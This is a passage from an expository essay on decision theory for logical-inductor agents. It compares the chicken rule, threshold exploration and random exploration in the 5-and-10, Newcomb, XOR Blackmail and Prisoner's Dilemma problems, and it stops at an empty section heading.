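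The inductor's learning need not correct the error, because its unconditional prices can all approach the truth while the conditional price stays wrong. "If A_n = 10 then U_n = 1" is a theorem for every n, so its price must tend to 1. But the agent always takes the five, so the price of "A_n = 10" tends to 0, and the conditional price is a ratio of two small numbers. Suppose "A_n = 10" costs 1 cent and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" costs a hundredth of a cent. The price of "if A_n = 10 then U_n = 1" is then just over 99 cents, which is nearly right, but the probability that U_n = 1 given A_n = 10 is only 1%.

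### What a proof of the true payoff changes

Slepnev replied to Garrabrant that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule, so the problem seemed to come from the approximation rather than from what it approximates. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on logical inductors, agreed that provability could solve this example. The prices could be required to obey propositional logic exactly each day and to give probability 1 to everything already proved. Then "A = 10 and U is not 1" would have a price of exactly zero, and the expectation of U conditional on "A = 10" would be exactly 1 as long as "A = 10" had a positive price.

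Eisenstat added that the 5-and-10 problem was mainly an illustration. Garrabrant's real concern was problems where nobody can prove in time what each action leads to, so the agent has to generalise from earlier cases. Eisenstat thought such problems would need new ideas beyond those of modal UDT.

In 2018 Alex Appel, who was studying how logical inductors behave in decision problems, found a more serious problem with Garrabrant's argument. Appel argued that the ordinary inductor of the 2016 paper can overwhelm the rich trader without any new requirement on its prices, because of how the Budgeter limits a trader's orders.

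The Budgeter finds the plausible world in which the day's order would do worst relative to the money the trader has there. If the loss would exceed that money, the Budgeter scales the order down until it no longer does. Suppose a trader with $1 left orders shares of an unproved sentence at 20 cents each. It could lose the whole price, so the Budgeter allows it five shares. Now suppose the deductive process has published the sentence. The sentence is then true in every remaining plausible world, so each share brings a sure gain of 80 cents and the Budgeter doesn't limit the order.

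Applied to the two bills, the objection runs as follows.

1. The rich trader keeps the expected utility of the ten near 0 with very large bets.
2. A proof appears that taking the ten yields the full $10, or U = 1 in Garrabrant's units.
3. A contract on "U = 1 if A = 10" can no longer lose. If the agent takes the ten, the contract pays, and if not, the market refunds it.
4. Some small trader has been waiting for such a proof. It now orders the largest number of these contracts it can write down. Repeated squaring makes that number enormous, growing with the day at a double-exponential rate (like 2 to the power 2ⁿ).
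5. The Trading Firm gives the small trader little weight, but that weight is fixed, and the order soon dwarfs it. The rich trader's orders are still subject to its budget. The conditional price rises towards $1, and the agent takes the ten.

The objection applies to Garrabrant's own example, because the utility is defined as U = A / 10. The proof that the ten has utility 1 is a line or two long, and any reasonable deductive process will soon output it. Appel concluded that the argument does not show that different logical inductors can settle on different bills.

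However, Appel suspected that the conclusion was true for another reason. Because of the loophole, a proof that an action has a certain result can determine what the agent does. Löb's theorem requires this kind of link between a statement being provable and its being true, so spurious proofs might also be a problem inside the market. If a proof that the ten pays nothing appeared first, unlimited bets would push the price in that direction and the agent would take the five. Appel strongly suspected, but did not prove, that one could make any given logical inductor settle on either bill by arranging the order in which proofs appear.

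Garrabrant's argument still has force where Eisenstat had located its interest. Suppose that the payoff of the ten depends on a computation that will finish long after the agent must choose. On day n there are then plausible worlds in which the ten pays nothing. Contracts on the ten could lose money in those worlds, so the Budgeter limits the small trader to what it can afford, and the rich trader can outbid it. By the time a proof arrives, the agent has taken the five and the market has refunded the contracts. Appel's loophole requires a proof before the decision, and an agent that has to learn from experience often has none. (Appel also designed a modified inductor that closes the loophole by capping the size of every trade.)

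It is harder to say how often a market would contain such a rich trader. When a reader asked whether the example represented the basic difficulty, Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to fall back on something like worst-case analysis. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but admitted that this was a difficult question. A designer could put better traders at the head of the list, but would have to know which opinions about untaken actions are right in order to choose them.

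### The threshold rule

Garrabrant considered exploration as a fix and described it as the analogue of the chicken rule. His revised agent chooses a small number ε and follows these steps.

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the five.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the ten.
3. Otherwise take the five if its conditional expectation is higher, and the ten if not.

The first two steps are the threshold rule. The agent checks the inductor's price for its own action and takes the action if the price is too low, without tossing a coin.

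Suppose the agent has come to prefer the ten. It then takes the five only when step 1 applies, so "A_n = 5" is true exactly when its own price is below ε. This resembles the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"), with a low price in place of falsehood.

One can also write the self-reference directly. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S_n for each day such that PA proves

S_n ↔ P_n(S_n) < ε.

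S_n is true if and only if the inductor gives it a probability below ε on day n. An agent can explore whenever S_n is true, and then take the action it least expects to take while exploring. This works for any number of actions.

If the inductor became sure of S_n, the price of S_n would be far above ε, which would make S_n false. If it became sure that S_n was false, the price would be below ε, which would make S_n true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a general result about such sentences, which they call paradox resistance. For any rational number p between 0 and 1, if PA proves that the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, then that price tends to p as n grows. The price of S_n therefore tends to ε.

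The theorem applies to S_n as stated. It doesn't quite apply to "A_n = 5" under the threshold rule, because that sentence is related to its price in the required way only when the agent prefers the ten, and PA may be unable to prove in advance that it does. But the trading behind the theorem works the same way on every day when the agent prefers the ten.

### An example with a threshold of 0.05

Let ε = 0.05, suppose that the agent has come to prefer the ten, and consider shares of "the agent takes the five today".

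At a price of 0.02, the probability is below the threshold, so the agent takes the five and each share pays $1. Buyers gain 98 cents per share, and sellers lose the same amount. A trader that has noticed the pattern will buy whenever it sees such a price, and its orders will push the price up.

At a price of 0.08, the probability is above the threshold, so the agent takes the ten and the shares pay nothing. Sellers gain 8 cents a share from buyers, and further sales push the price down.

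The price can therefore settle only around 0.05. It cannot be reliably below 0.05, because buyers would then always win, or reliably at or above it, because sellers would. Suppose that the agent takes the five on a fraction f of days while the price is extremely close to 5 cents. A buyer gains 95 cents on those days and loses 5 cents on the others, so its average gain per share is

0.95f − 0.05(1 − f) = f − 0.05.

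This is zero only if f = 0.05. If the agent took the five more often, buying every day would be profitable, and if it took the five less often, selling every day would be. The price is therefore just below the threshold on about one day in twenty, and at or just above it on the others.

Such a price exists because traders' orders must vary continuously with the price. If a trader could buy heavily at every price below 0.05 and sell heavily at every other price, no price would balance its orders. Continuous orders must pass through zero somewhere between buying and selling. Continuity also means that the trader in effect can't distinguish 0.0499999 from 0.0500001, although that difference decides which bill the agent takes.

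This is also why the agent cannot predict its own exploration. The inductor learns to describe its current beliefs accurately, so it becomes nearly certain that the price of S_n lies between 0.04 and 0.06. But Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about this self-knowledge doesn't cover prices within a small margin of a boundary, and the price of S_n is that close to 0.05. The agent also has no efficient way to identify days when exploration is more likely. If a trader could pick out a series of days on which the agent explored 10% of the time, it could buy shares at 5 cents and make an average of 5 cents on each, and the market would have to adjust. Someone with enough computing power to calculate the day's price precisely can still find out whether the agent explores.

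If the agent takes the five one time in twenty, its average payoff in dollars is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75.

Compared with always taking the $10, exploration costs an average of 25 cents per decision. With a threshold of ε, the cost is 5ε dollars. A designer can make this as small as desired by lowering ε, but the agent then learns more slowly about the action it rejects.

### What the theorems guarantee about frequencies

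The calculation assumed that the agent explores on 5% of days, but the theorems guarantee something weaker. Let f_n be the fraction of the sentences S_1 to S_n that are true, which is the frequency of exploration up to day n. By Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem of recurring unbiasedness, the difference between the average price and f_n comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often. Since the price tends to 0.05, f_n also comes arbitrarily close to 0.05 infinitely often. If f_n converges, its limit is 0.05, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

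The same paper gives an example in which a running frequency never settles down even though the prices are reasonable. The sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group say that the same very remote digit of π is even. An inductor that can't predict these digits should price every sentence near 50%. But each group is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so at the end of a true group at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and at the end of a false group at most 10% are. The theorem does not rule out similar swings in the agent's exploration, perhaps including long stretches when it takes the five much more often than one day in twenty. If so, its average payoff keeps returning to 9.75 but does not converge to it.

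This is why Garrabrant's result is that the lower density of taking the five is at most ε. The lower density is the lowest level that the running frequency keeps approaching however long one waits. The result rules out an agent whose running frequency of taking the five eventually stays above 5%, but it sets no upper limit on the frequency during any particular stretch.

The agent keeps exploring forever. If S_n were true on only finitely many days, f_n would converge to 0 and could not keep returning to 0.05.

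A stronger guarantee holds for a series of days far enough apart that a fast program can work out whether the agent explored on one day before the next in the series arrives. On such a series, the frequency of exploration converges to 0.05. The gaps must be very long, because working this out means recomputing the inductor's prices, and the known algorithm for those is extremely slow. An agent that used an outside random source would have a simpler guarantee, since the frequency of independent random events converges with probability 1.

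### How exploration ruins the misleading trader

When the rich trader faces an agent that follows the threshold rule, the trader succeeds at first, and the agent prefers the five. Step 2 of the rule then makes the agent take the ten if the price of "A = 10" falls below 0.05. By the same reasoning as before, the price settles near 0.05, and the agent takes the ten about one day in twenty.

On those days the market doesn't refund contracts about the ten. The rich trader has been selling contracts on "U = 1 if A = 10" for almost nothing, and it now owes nearly $1 on each. Suppose it has $1,000,000 and must sell 1,000 contracts a day to keep the price down. Each exploration costs it about $1,000, or $50 a day on average, so its money would last about 20,000 days. In practice it would run out sooner, because the buyers grow richer and can place larger orders, which the trader has to match. Its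 accurate bets about the five earn nothing to offset the loss. When its money runs out, the Budgeter stops its orders, the expected utility of the ten rises towards 1, and the agent starts to prefer the ten.

The trader might try to prevent exploration by keeping the price of "A = 10" at 6 cents, just above the threshold. The agent would then never take the ten, and the contracts about it would never settle. But "A = 10" would be false every day, and the trader would have to keep buying shares of it at 6 cents. These are ordinary shares, which the market doesn't refund, so protecting its false claim about the ten would also ruin the trader.

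A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested giving money, before each decision, to traders who bet on every action, so that the market would assign each action a probability of at least ε without the agent having to take it. Eisenstat replied that this would not make the misleading trader lose anything. Its contracts are void unless the agent takes the ten, so the agent must sometimes take it, even if the market already gives that action a positive probability.

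Exploration does not require a proof of what the ten is worth before the agent chooses, so it also works in the cases that Appel's objection leaves open. The deductive process only has to output the result afterwards. Today's inductor can then learn from days when earlier, simpler versions of the agent explored, if today's problem resembles theirs.

Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, build a similar requirement into their definition of a rational agent. Their agent also faces a series of decision problems without knowing every mathematical truth. It must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove accurate. Testing a hypothesis about an action means taking that action, so the agent must try actions that currently look unpromising.

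The loss of 25 cents per decision is small because the worse option in this example is still a $5 bill. Garrabrant warned that taking a bad action with probability ε could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. He was more troubled that the agent can now take the same action for two reasons, either because it expects the most from it or because the threshold rule applied, and the action may have different results depending on the reason. He showed that such an agent does badly when its payoff depends on a prediction of what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant later described the general problem that an agent has no guarantee of learning realistic counterfactuals unless it explores, and still gets some cases wrong when it does.

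## Are the two rules really the same rule?

Under both the chicken rule and the threshold rule, an agent that becomes too sure it will not take an action takes it. But an agent with a sound proof system never uses its chicken rule, whereas exploration helps only if the agent actually takes the actions it expects to reject. Garrabrant called the two rules analogous but did not work out the connection. Demski works it out in *Troll Bridge*, a post about the decision problem of that name, by listing four rules, each slightly different from the one before.

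1. **Chicken rule:** if you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
2. **Zero rule:** if your probability of taking an action is 0, take it.
3. **Threshold rule:** if your probability of taking an action is below ε, take it. (Demski calls this "epsilon-chicken".)
4. **Random exploration:** take the action with probability ε, using an outside source of randomness.

### From a proof to a probability of zero

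The chicken rule depends on what PA proves, and the zero rule depends on what probabilities the agent assigns. If the agent gives probability 0 to every sentence PA refutes, then the zero rule applies whenever the chicken rule does. If it also gives a positive probability to every sentence PA does not refute, then the zero rule applies only when the chicken rule does. Demski notes that the rules are then exactly the same.

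A logical inductor can violate either assumption on a given day. It may give a refutable sentence a positive price because the refutation is long, and it may price an undecided sentence at zero for a while. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its limiting prices satisfy both assumptions. The equivalence therefore holds in the limit, but only approximately before then.

The rules also have different purposes. The chicken rule keeps out spurious proofs, while the zero rule avoids conditional probabilities of 0/0. Demski describes the zero rule as telling the agent what to do when evidential decision theory gives no answer. An agent with sound beliefs never encounters that case, just as it never triggers the chicken rule.

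### From zero to a small number

The step from zero to ε is by analogy. Demski justifies it on the grounds that an agent has little experience of events it considers very unlikely, so its beliefs about their consequences are probably poor. The threshold rule treats such beliefs as if they were undefined.

Appel's *Musings on Exploration* supports this with a theorem about efficient estimation. A conditional probability is a ratio, so dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose the price of "A = 10 and U = 1" may be wrong by up to a tenth of a cent. If "A = 10" costs 50 cents, the conditional price is wrong by at most a fifth of a cent. If "A = 10" costs a tenth of a cent, the error can be as large as a dollar. The conditional price gradually becomes less reliable as the action becomes less likely, so it makes sense to intervene before the action's probability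 reaches zero, although the argument doesn't determine at what probability to do so.

However, a sound agent never explores under the zero rule, and this step makes it explore infinitely often, however small the positive ε is. As ε falls towards zero, the losses from exploration shrink smoothly towards zero, but the agent keeps getting evidence from exploring until ε is exactly zero.

The threshold rule also needs a series of decisions. In a single decision, there may be no reason for the agent's probability to be near ε. The probability approaches ε because traders have won and lost money on many earlier decisions of the same kind. The chicken rule needs no such history, and protects an agent that chooses only once.

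### From the agent's own beliefs to a coin

Demski considers the threshold rule and random exploration very similar. The threshold rule gets pseudorandomness from the agent's own probabilities, and random exploration gets randomness from outside the agent. In both cases the agent cannot tell beforehand when it will explore.

But random exploration is not a diagonal rule, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about its action. Suppose the agent learns in advance how today's coin will land. It can then be correctly certain that it will leave the five. An agent with the threshold rule can't be correctly certain of this, whatever it learns, because its certainty would make it take the five.

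Some agents need random exploration but not the chicken rule. Demski observes that this is true of a typical reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions bring reward by trying them. It must explore, but it does no logical reasoning, so proofs about what it will do don't affect it.

Demski also describes an agent that reasons logically and uses both rules. It sometimes flips a coin to choose its action. Otherwise it applies the chicken rule, taking any action to which it gives probability 0, and compares expected utilities only if there is no such action. As long as the agent's beliefs are consistent, the coin already keeps every probability above zero, so the chicken rule never applies. Random exploration can therefore keep every action possible without the chicken rule, but the chicken rule can't replace exploration because it never produces an example of the action.

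### Models and experience

*Troll Bridge* suggests that the chicken rule and exploration serve a common function. The chicken rule ensures that, for each action, the agent's beliefs have a model in which it takes that action, so it can reason sensibly about it. Exploration ensures that the agent has experience of each action, so it can reasonably estimate the consequences.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. By a basic result of logic, if PA does not refute a sentence, the sentence is true in some model of PA. When modal UDT considers the five before the ten, it takes the five if and only if PA is inconsistent (□⊥). PA is consistent, but □⊥ is true in some of its models. Such a model contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and one of these satisfies PA's definition of a proof of 0 = 1. In this model the agent takes the five, and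 the world program gives it 5. We can therefore reason in PA about what happens if the agent takes the five without reaching a contradiction, although the agent never takes it.

An agent that explores has a record of days on which it actually took the action and received the result. If its estimate was wrong, traders lost money on those days. A model of PA can't correct an estimate in this way, because it shows only that the agent's assumptions do not rule the action out.

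Appel instead describes exploration as implicit in proof-based decision theory and explicit in LIDT. If PA proves that a modal UDT agent won't take an action, it also vacuously proves that the action has good results, so the agent takes it. An LIDT agent has a separate instruction to take the action. In Appel's view, both methods preserve a possibility in which the agent takes the action, as a model in modal UDT and as a small probability in LIDT, so that the agent can condition on it.

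Designers can write the rule explicitly or implicitly, whether the agent uses proofs or probabilities. Slepnev's 2011 agent used proofs and had an explicit chicken step. *Musings on Exploration* describes a learning algorithm that explores in two ways. It systematically overestimates the payoff of actions it hasn't taken, which resembles the implicit rule in modal UDT, and it takes historically rare actions at a slowly declining rate, which resembles the threshold rule. Unlike modal UDT, this algorithm takes the untried actions and so tests its overestimates against evidence.

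A commenter on Appel's post narrowed the gap between models and experience by pointing out that a logical inductor learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, which need not happen in its own lifetime. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same two bills. The experience would then come from a calculation, as a proof does, and exploration could help even with a decision the agent faces only once. Appel replied that the standard form of LIDT still requires infinitely many exploration steps, so agents of this kind would not explore any less. The simulation is useful because the simulated agent sometimes takes the five; otherwise it would not show what happens when an agent does so.

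### One equation with two solutions

The resemblance between the rules is closest in the equations that describe them. Let F stand for "the agent takes the five", and suppose that the agent prefers the ten unless its diagonal rule applies. Under the chicken rule,

F ↔ □¬F.

Under the threshold rule, the agent takes the five when P(F) is below ε, or equivalently when it is more than 1 − ε sure that it won't:

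F ↔ P(¬F) > 1 − ε.

The second equation is the first with "PA proves" replaced by "the agent is more than 1 − ε sure", but their solutions differ. The first equation gives F ↔ □⊥, so F is false and the agent never takes the five. In the second, the agent's probability for F settles near ε, and the agent takes the five again and again.

The difference comes from what the agent knows about its own beliefs. The solution of the first equation used PA's ability to verify its own proofs to get from □¬F to □□¬F, and from there to a contradiction in PA.

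To repeat the argument for the second equation, let ε = 0.05 and suppose the price of F is 4.99 cents. The agent is then 95.01% sure that it will leave the five, so the rule applies. The argument next requires the agent to be more than 95% sure that it is this confident. But the equation makes "the agent is this confident" equivalent to F, so a well-calibrated market prices that statement at about 5 cents too. The agent therefore gives only about a 5% probability to the price being below the threshold, even though it is. The argument stops there, and the agent takes the five without contradiction.

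### Why Löb's theorem fails at 95%

Proof-based agents fall for spurious proofs because of Löb's theorem, so it matters whether the theorem still holds when confidence replaces proof. A reply to *Musings on Exploration* reports that it does not go through if □φ means P(φ) ≥ 0.95. The standard proof relies on three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
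- **Distribution:** PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
- **Introspection:** PA proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

Necessitation has a rough counterpart for a logical inductor, since the prices of theorems tend to 1. Distribution fails for probabilities in general. Suppose someone rolls a fair twenty-sided die. Let φ be "the die does not show 1" and let ψ be "the die shows neither 1 nor 2". The probability of φ is 0.95. The conditional φ → ψ is false only if the die shows 2, so its probability is also 0.95. But the probability of ψ is only 0.90, so an agent that is 95% sure of both premises can be less than 95% sure of the conclusion.

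The proof of Löb's theorem uses this kind of step. It constructs a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ, then derives φ from ψ and □ψ. If the agent gives each of these premises a probability of 0.95, it may give φ only 0.90. The loss would disappear if the agent were completely certain of □ψ whenever □ψ was true. But introspection can fail too, as it did with the price of 4.99 cents, so the agent cannot always rely on that certainty.

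The theorem itself also fails, as a variant of Henkin's sentence shows. Let H be true if and only if the agent gives H a probability of at least 0.95. By H's definition, PA proves that if the agent is this sure of H, then H is true. If Löb's theorem held for this kind of confidence, PA would therefore prove H. But H is true if its probability is near 1 and false if its probability is near 0, so either probability would be accurate, and nothing forces the market to assign the high one.

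Löb's theorem fails for a logical inductor because 95% confidence takes the place of proof, not because the inductor has limited computing power. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed. Such agents can use it to establish mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by writing proofs about each other.

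This doesn't make a logical inductor immune to Löb's theorem. If PA proves something about the agent, the deductive process will eventually output it, and the market will come to assign it high probability. The failure at 95% means only that a belief short of proof need not make itself true, as a proof can. The commenter who reported it thought that the chicken rule and exploration seemed closely analogous on current understanding, but that the analogy might well disappear once researchers understood both better. The commenter's example was tiling, the question of whether an agent would build successors that reason as it does. Known results about tiling in purely logical settings depend heavily on Löb's theorem, so an agent's reasons for keeping exploration could be very different from its reasons for keeping the chicken rule.

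### Never acting and sometimes acting

If the worse action were fatal instead of merely worth less, exploration would eventually kill the agent. The chicken rule would still not harm a sound agent, because the agent never triggers it.

One reply is that the agent can't see this difference. The same commenter notes that the chicken step never needs to occur, but that the agent can't know this without knowing that its proof system is sound. To the agent, both rules look like a commitment to take a bad action in some circumstances. This explains why an agent might reason about the two commitments in similar ways, but their results still differ. An agent that explores really loses the $5, and it gets its evidence by actually taking the action.

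The rules also solve different problems. When PA cannot prove what utility an action would yield, the chicken rule keeps PA from proving that the agent won't take the action, but it doesn't tell the agent what the action is worth. An agent that explores can estimate that utility from earlier cases.

This difference bears on the exchange between Slepnev and Eisenstat under Garrabrant's post. Slepnev remarked that agents with a halting oracle do not need the chicken rule. This is weaker evidence against a common rule than it first appears, because modal UDT still takes any action it can refute if it hasn't already found a better reason to take another. It just has no separate step for doing so. Eisenstat's answer, that learning from past cases needs new ideas, is stronger evidence against a common rule. He said it would be interesting if more of the analogy held, but he thought the two problems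 were of different kinds.

The threshold rule makes the agent act against its own confident prediction, as the chicken rule does, and give up some utility to gather evidence, as random exploration does. The table compares all three rules in the 5-and-10 problem, for an agent that prefers the ten.

| | Chicken rule | Threshold rule | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent takes the five | PA proves that it won't | Its probability of doing so is below ε | An outside random source selects the five |
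| Can it be sure of leaving the five, and be right? | No | No | Yes, if it learns the random outcome first |
| How often it takes the five | Never, if PA is sound | At a rate that keeps returning to ε | At a rate of ε in the long run |
| Average cost per decision | Nothing | About 5ε dollars | 5ε dollars |
| What the rule secures | Consistent reasoning about the five | Defined estimates and experience of the five | Defined estimates and experience of the five |
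| Does it need repeated decisions? | No | Yes | Yes, to learn from the results |

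## What happens when others can predict the agent but not its exploration?

By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action that nobody expected. If the payoff also depends on what others expect, this evidence can be accurate and still lead the agent to do much worse than it could have.

### A predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, but the closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone. Slepnev's predictor ran the agent's code, so it was never wrong. In Garrabrant's version, the predictor is the agent's logical inductor, which cannot predict when the agent will explore.

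The agent again follows the threshold rule and chooses between the two bills, but its utility is now

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

P_n(A_n = 5) is the price on day n of "the agent takes the five", so the agent gets a little more for taking the ten and much more for being expected to take the five. The illustration below omits the division by 1000, which only rescales the utility, and assumes ε = 0.05.

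An agent that takes the five except when it explores faces a price near 0.95, so it usually gets 5 + 95 = 100. An agent that takes the ten except when it explores usually gets 10 + 5 = 15. In general, if the agent takes the five with frequency p and the price matches that frequency, its average payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 95p.

It should therefore take the five as often as possible. An LIDT agent learns to do the opposite. Suppose it starts by taking the five except on about one day in twenty, when it explores and takes the ten. The price of "A = 5" is still about 0.95 on those days, so the agent gets 105 instead of 100. Traders learn that the ten is worth 5 more, and the agent starts to prefer it. As it takes the ten more often, the price of "A = 5" falls, and the payoff from either bill falls too. Eventually the agent gets 15 when it takes the ten and 10 when it explores and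 takes the five. The ten is still worth 5 more, so the agent keeps taking it.

The agent's estimates are correct throughout. At any price p, taking the five pays 5 + 100p and taking the ten pays 10 + 100p. The threshold rule makes the action depend on the price, but only through differences like that between 0.0499999 and 0.0500001, which changes the payoff by 0.00002. The agent therefore never sees the price move appreciably with the action it takes that day, although its habits determine the price over many days.

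### Evidential and causal versions of the agent

Philosophers usually expect EDT to take one box, because taking one box is good news about what the box contains. LIDT as described so far is evidential, since it uses conditional expectations, and researchers also call it LIEDT. Demski proved that LIEDT nevertheless comes to take both boxes, except when it explores, if the predictor uses the agent's own inductor. In his version, the closed box is worth 10 times the price p of "the agent takes one box", and taking one box costs the agent 1. The expectations approach

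E(U | one box) = 10p − 1 and E(U | both boxes) = 10p.

In the proof, the inductor has access to its own price p and exploration keeps both conditional expectations well defined, so traders eventually make both accurate. The expectation for taking both boxes is then higher by 1, whatever p is.

An outsider who knew nothing about the agent could learn something about the prediction by watching what the agent does. The agent already knows p, which screens off its action from the prediction, so it learns nothing more about the prediction from its own action. The usual argument that EDT takes one box assumes that the agent lacks this kind of knowledge about itself.

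If the predictor knows the action itself, including any exploration, taking one box yields 10 − 1 = 9 and taking both yields 0. The same holds on days when the agent explores, so LIEDT learns to take one box.

LICDT, a version of CDT built on logical inductors, learns the same thing. It estimates an action's value by conditioning on taking that action *while exploring*. As in a randomised trial, this assumes that nothing else in the world is correlated with the random action, so whatever follows the action must be its effect. The assumption fails when someone can predict the exploration.

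In a problem called XOR Blackmail, a researcher can predict both the agent and a rare disaster. He sends the agent a letter asking for money when exactly one of these is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. The agent loses 2 if the disaster happens and 1 if it pays. Paying doesn't prevent the disaster, so CDT is supposed to refuse. If the disaster happens on 1% of days, an agent that always refuses loses an average of 0.02 a day. An agent that always pays gets a letter on the other 99% of days and loses an average of 1.01 a day.

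LICDT looks only at days when it got a letter and explored. On those days, it lost 1 if it paid, because there was no disaster, and 2 if it refused, because there was a disaster. Demski proved that it therefore eventually pays whenever it gets a letter, except when it explores.

He later noticed that under the threshold rule this exception can cover almost every day. Suppose the disaster is much rarer than ε. If the agent paid often, nearly every letter would come on a day when it was going to pay, and the inductor would learn this. But once the agent is more than 1 − ε sure that it will pay, the rule makes it refuse. The researcher foresees the refusal and sends no letter unless the disaster is coming. With ε = 0.05 and a disaster once in 1,000 days, the agent ends up paying on only about 2% of days. This is close to the right behaviour, but the agent refuses because it is too sure it will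 pay, a reason Demski called "bonkers".

The same mechanism makes the agent lose the prize in another version of Newcomb's problem, where the closed box is now transparent and the predictor fills it only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. So whenever the agent sees a full box, it takes only that box. If this happened infinitely often, its confidence that it would take only the full box would approach 1. But the threshold rule makes it take both boxes once that confidence exceeds 1 − ε. The agent can therefore see a full box only finitely many times, and after that the box is always empty.

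### Decisions that survive being known

A decision is ratifiable if the chosen action still looks best to an agent that knows it has made that decision. Taking one box is not ratifiable when the predictor responds to the agent's general policy. An agent sure that it will take one box expects that box to be full, so it would do better by taking both. In Demski's view, logical inductors impose a form of ratifiability on both LIEDT and LICDT because they learn to predict the agent's policy so well.

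*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same restriction applies to much simpler learners. These learners keep an estimate of each action's value and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, where p is the probability that the agent's policy takes only that box. Taking both boxes adds 5. A policy therefore earns 5 + 5p on average, which is 10 for an agent that always takes one box and 5 for one that always takes both.

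Suppose the learner's estimates become accurate in the limit, and the probability of its taking an action with nearly the highest estimate tends to 1. Bell and colleagues proved that if its policy converges, every action the final policy takes must have the highest expected reward given that policy. In this problem, taking both boxes is the only policy that meets this condition, so the learner can't settle on the best policy. Lowering the exploration rate doesn't help, because the theorem applies even if the rate falls to zero, provided the learner still explores infinitely often.

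A learner that stops exploring can settle on taking one box, because it never finds out that taking both would pay 5 more. For such learners, Bell and colleagues could prove only that the actions the final policy takes are equally good given that policy, which is trivially true of an agent that always takes one box. Continued exploration would teach the agent that both boxes pay more, and acting on that true belief would halve its income.

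Their practical example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and the experiment may favour careful driving. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers start to cut them off, an effect the experiment did not measure.

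Ratifiability doesn't always lead to a bad result. In Death in Damascus, the agent must choose between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects the agent to be. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy. But a learner that gives nearly all the probability to the action it currently favours can't approach an even split, so its policy never converges.

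### Defecting against an imitator

Bell and colleagues note that if the agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, the policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

Garrabrant described how an evidential agent with a logical inductor reaches that outcome when its opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it. Suppose the imitator cooperates with probability q. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for cooperating against a defector), the agent expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from defecting.

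If the agent starts out cooperating, q is high. When it explores by defecting, the imitator doesn't foresee this and probably still cooperates, so defecting earns 1 more on average. The agent learns to defect, and the imitator learns to expect it. With ε = 0.05, the agent's usual payoff falls from about 1.9 to about 1.1. The agent sees the imitator becoming less cooperative, but treats this as independent of its own action on any given day.

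Modal UDT cooperated with its twin because PA could prove that two identical programs act alike. An agent that learns by exploring can rely only on its record of past outcomes, in which the other player cooperated when the agent unexpectedly defected.

### Exploring where others can see it

*Predictable Exploration*, a research post from October 2017, starts by arguing that ordinary exploration shows an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. The direct remedy is to explore on a schedule that others can predict. In Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, the price of "A = 5" would then be near 1 on days when the agent was scheduled to take the five, and the agent would get about 105. On days when it was scheduled to take the ten, it would get about 10, so it would have the evidence it needs to prefer the five.

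However, the agent's own inductor could predict the schedule too. On a day when it predicted that the agent would take the five, it would assign "A = 10" a probability near zero. The expectation conditional on taking the ten would then again be a ratio of two tiny numbers, which is what exploration was meant to prevent.

Even with good estimates, the agent would do badly in games. If its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma can see that the agent is about to cooperate, the opponent can defect, and the agent learns that cooperating predictably gets a poor result. The agent also can't learn when it would do better to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, by trying one predictable action at a time.

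The post therefore proposes exploring over policies, which specify how the agent responds to what it believes. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. Let the other player cooperate with probability q, and let NicerBot correctly estimate this and add a small margin δ. With the payoffs above, the other player's expected payoff is

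1 + 2(q + δ) − q = 1 + q + 2δ,

as long as q + δ is at most 1. The payoff rises with q, so the other player should cooperate almost all the time. If the agent occasionally and visibly adopted NicerBot, other players would respond by cooperating. It would learn that the policy works, and would start using it on ordinary days as well.

The outcome depends on the other players. An LIEDT or LICDT opponent still defects, because it treats NicerBot's estimate of it as fixed. A very shrewd opponent also defects, because it can teach the agent to adopt a policy much more generous than NicerBot by cooperating only with such policies. Exploring over policies doesn't by itself solve the problem with the inductor, which can still predict the exploration.

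### Letting an earlier market choose

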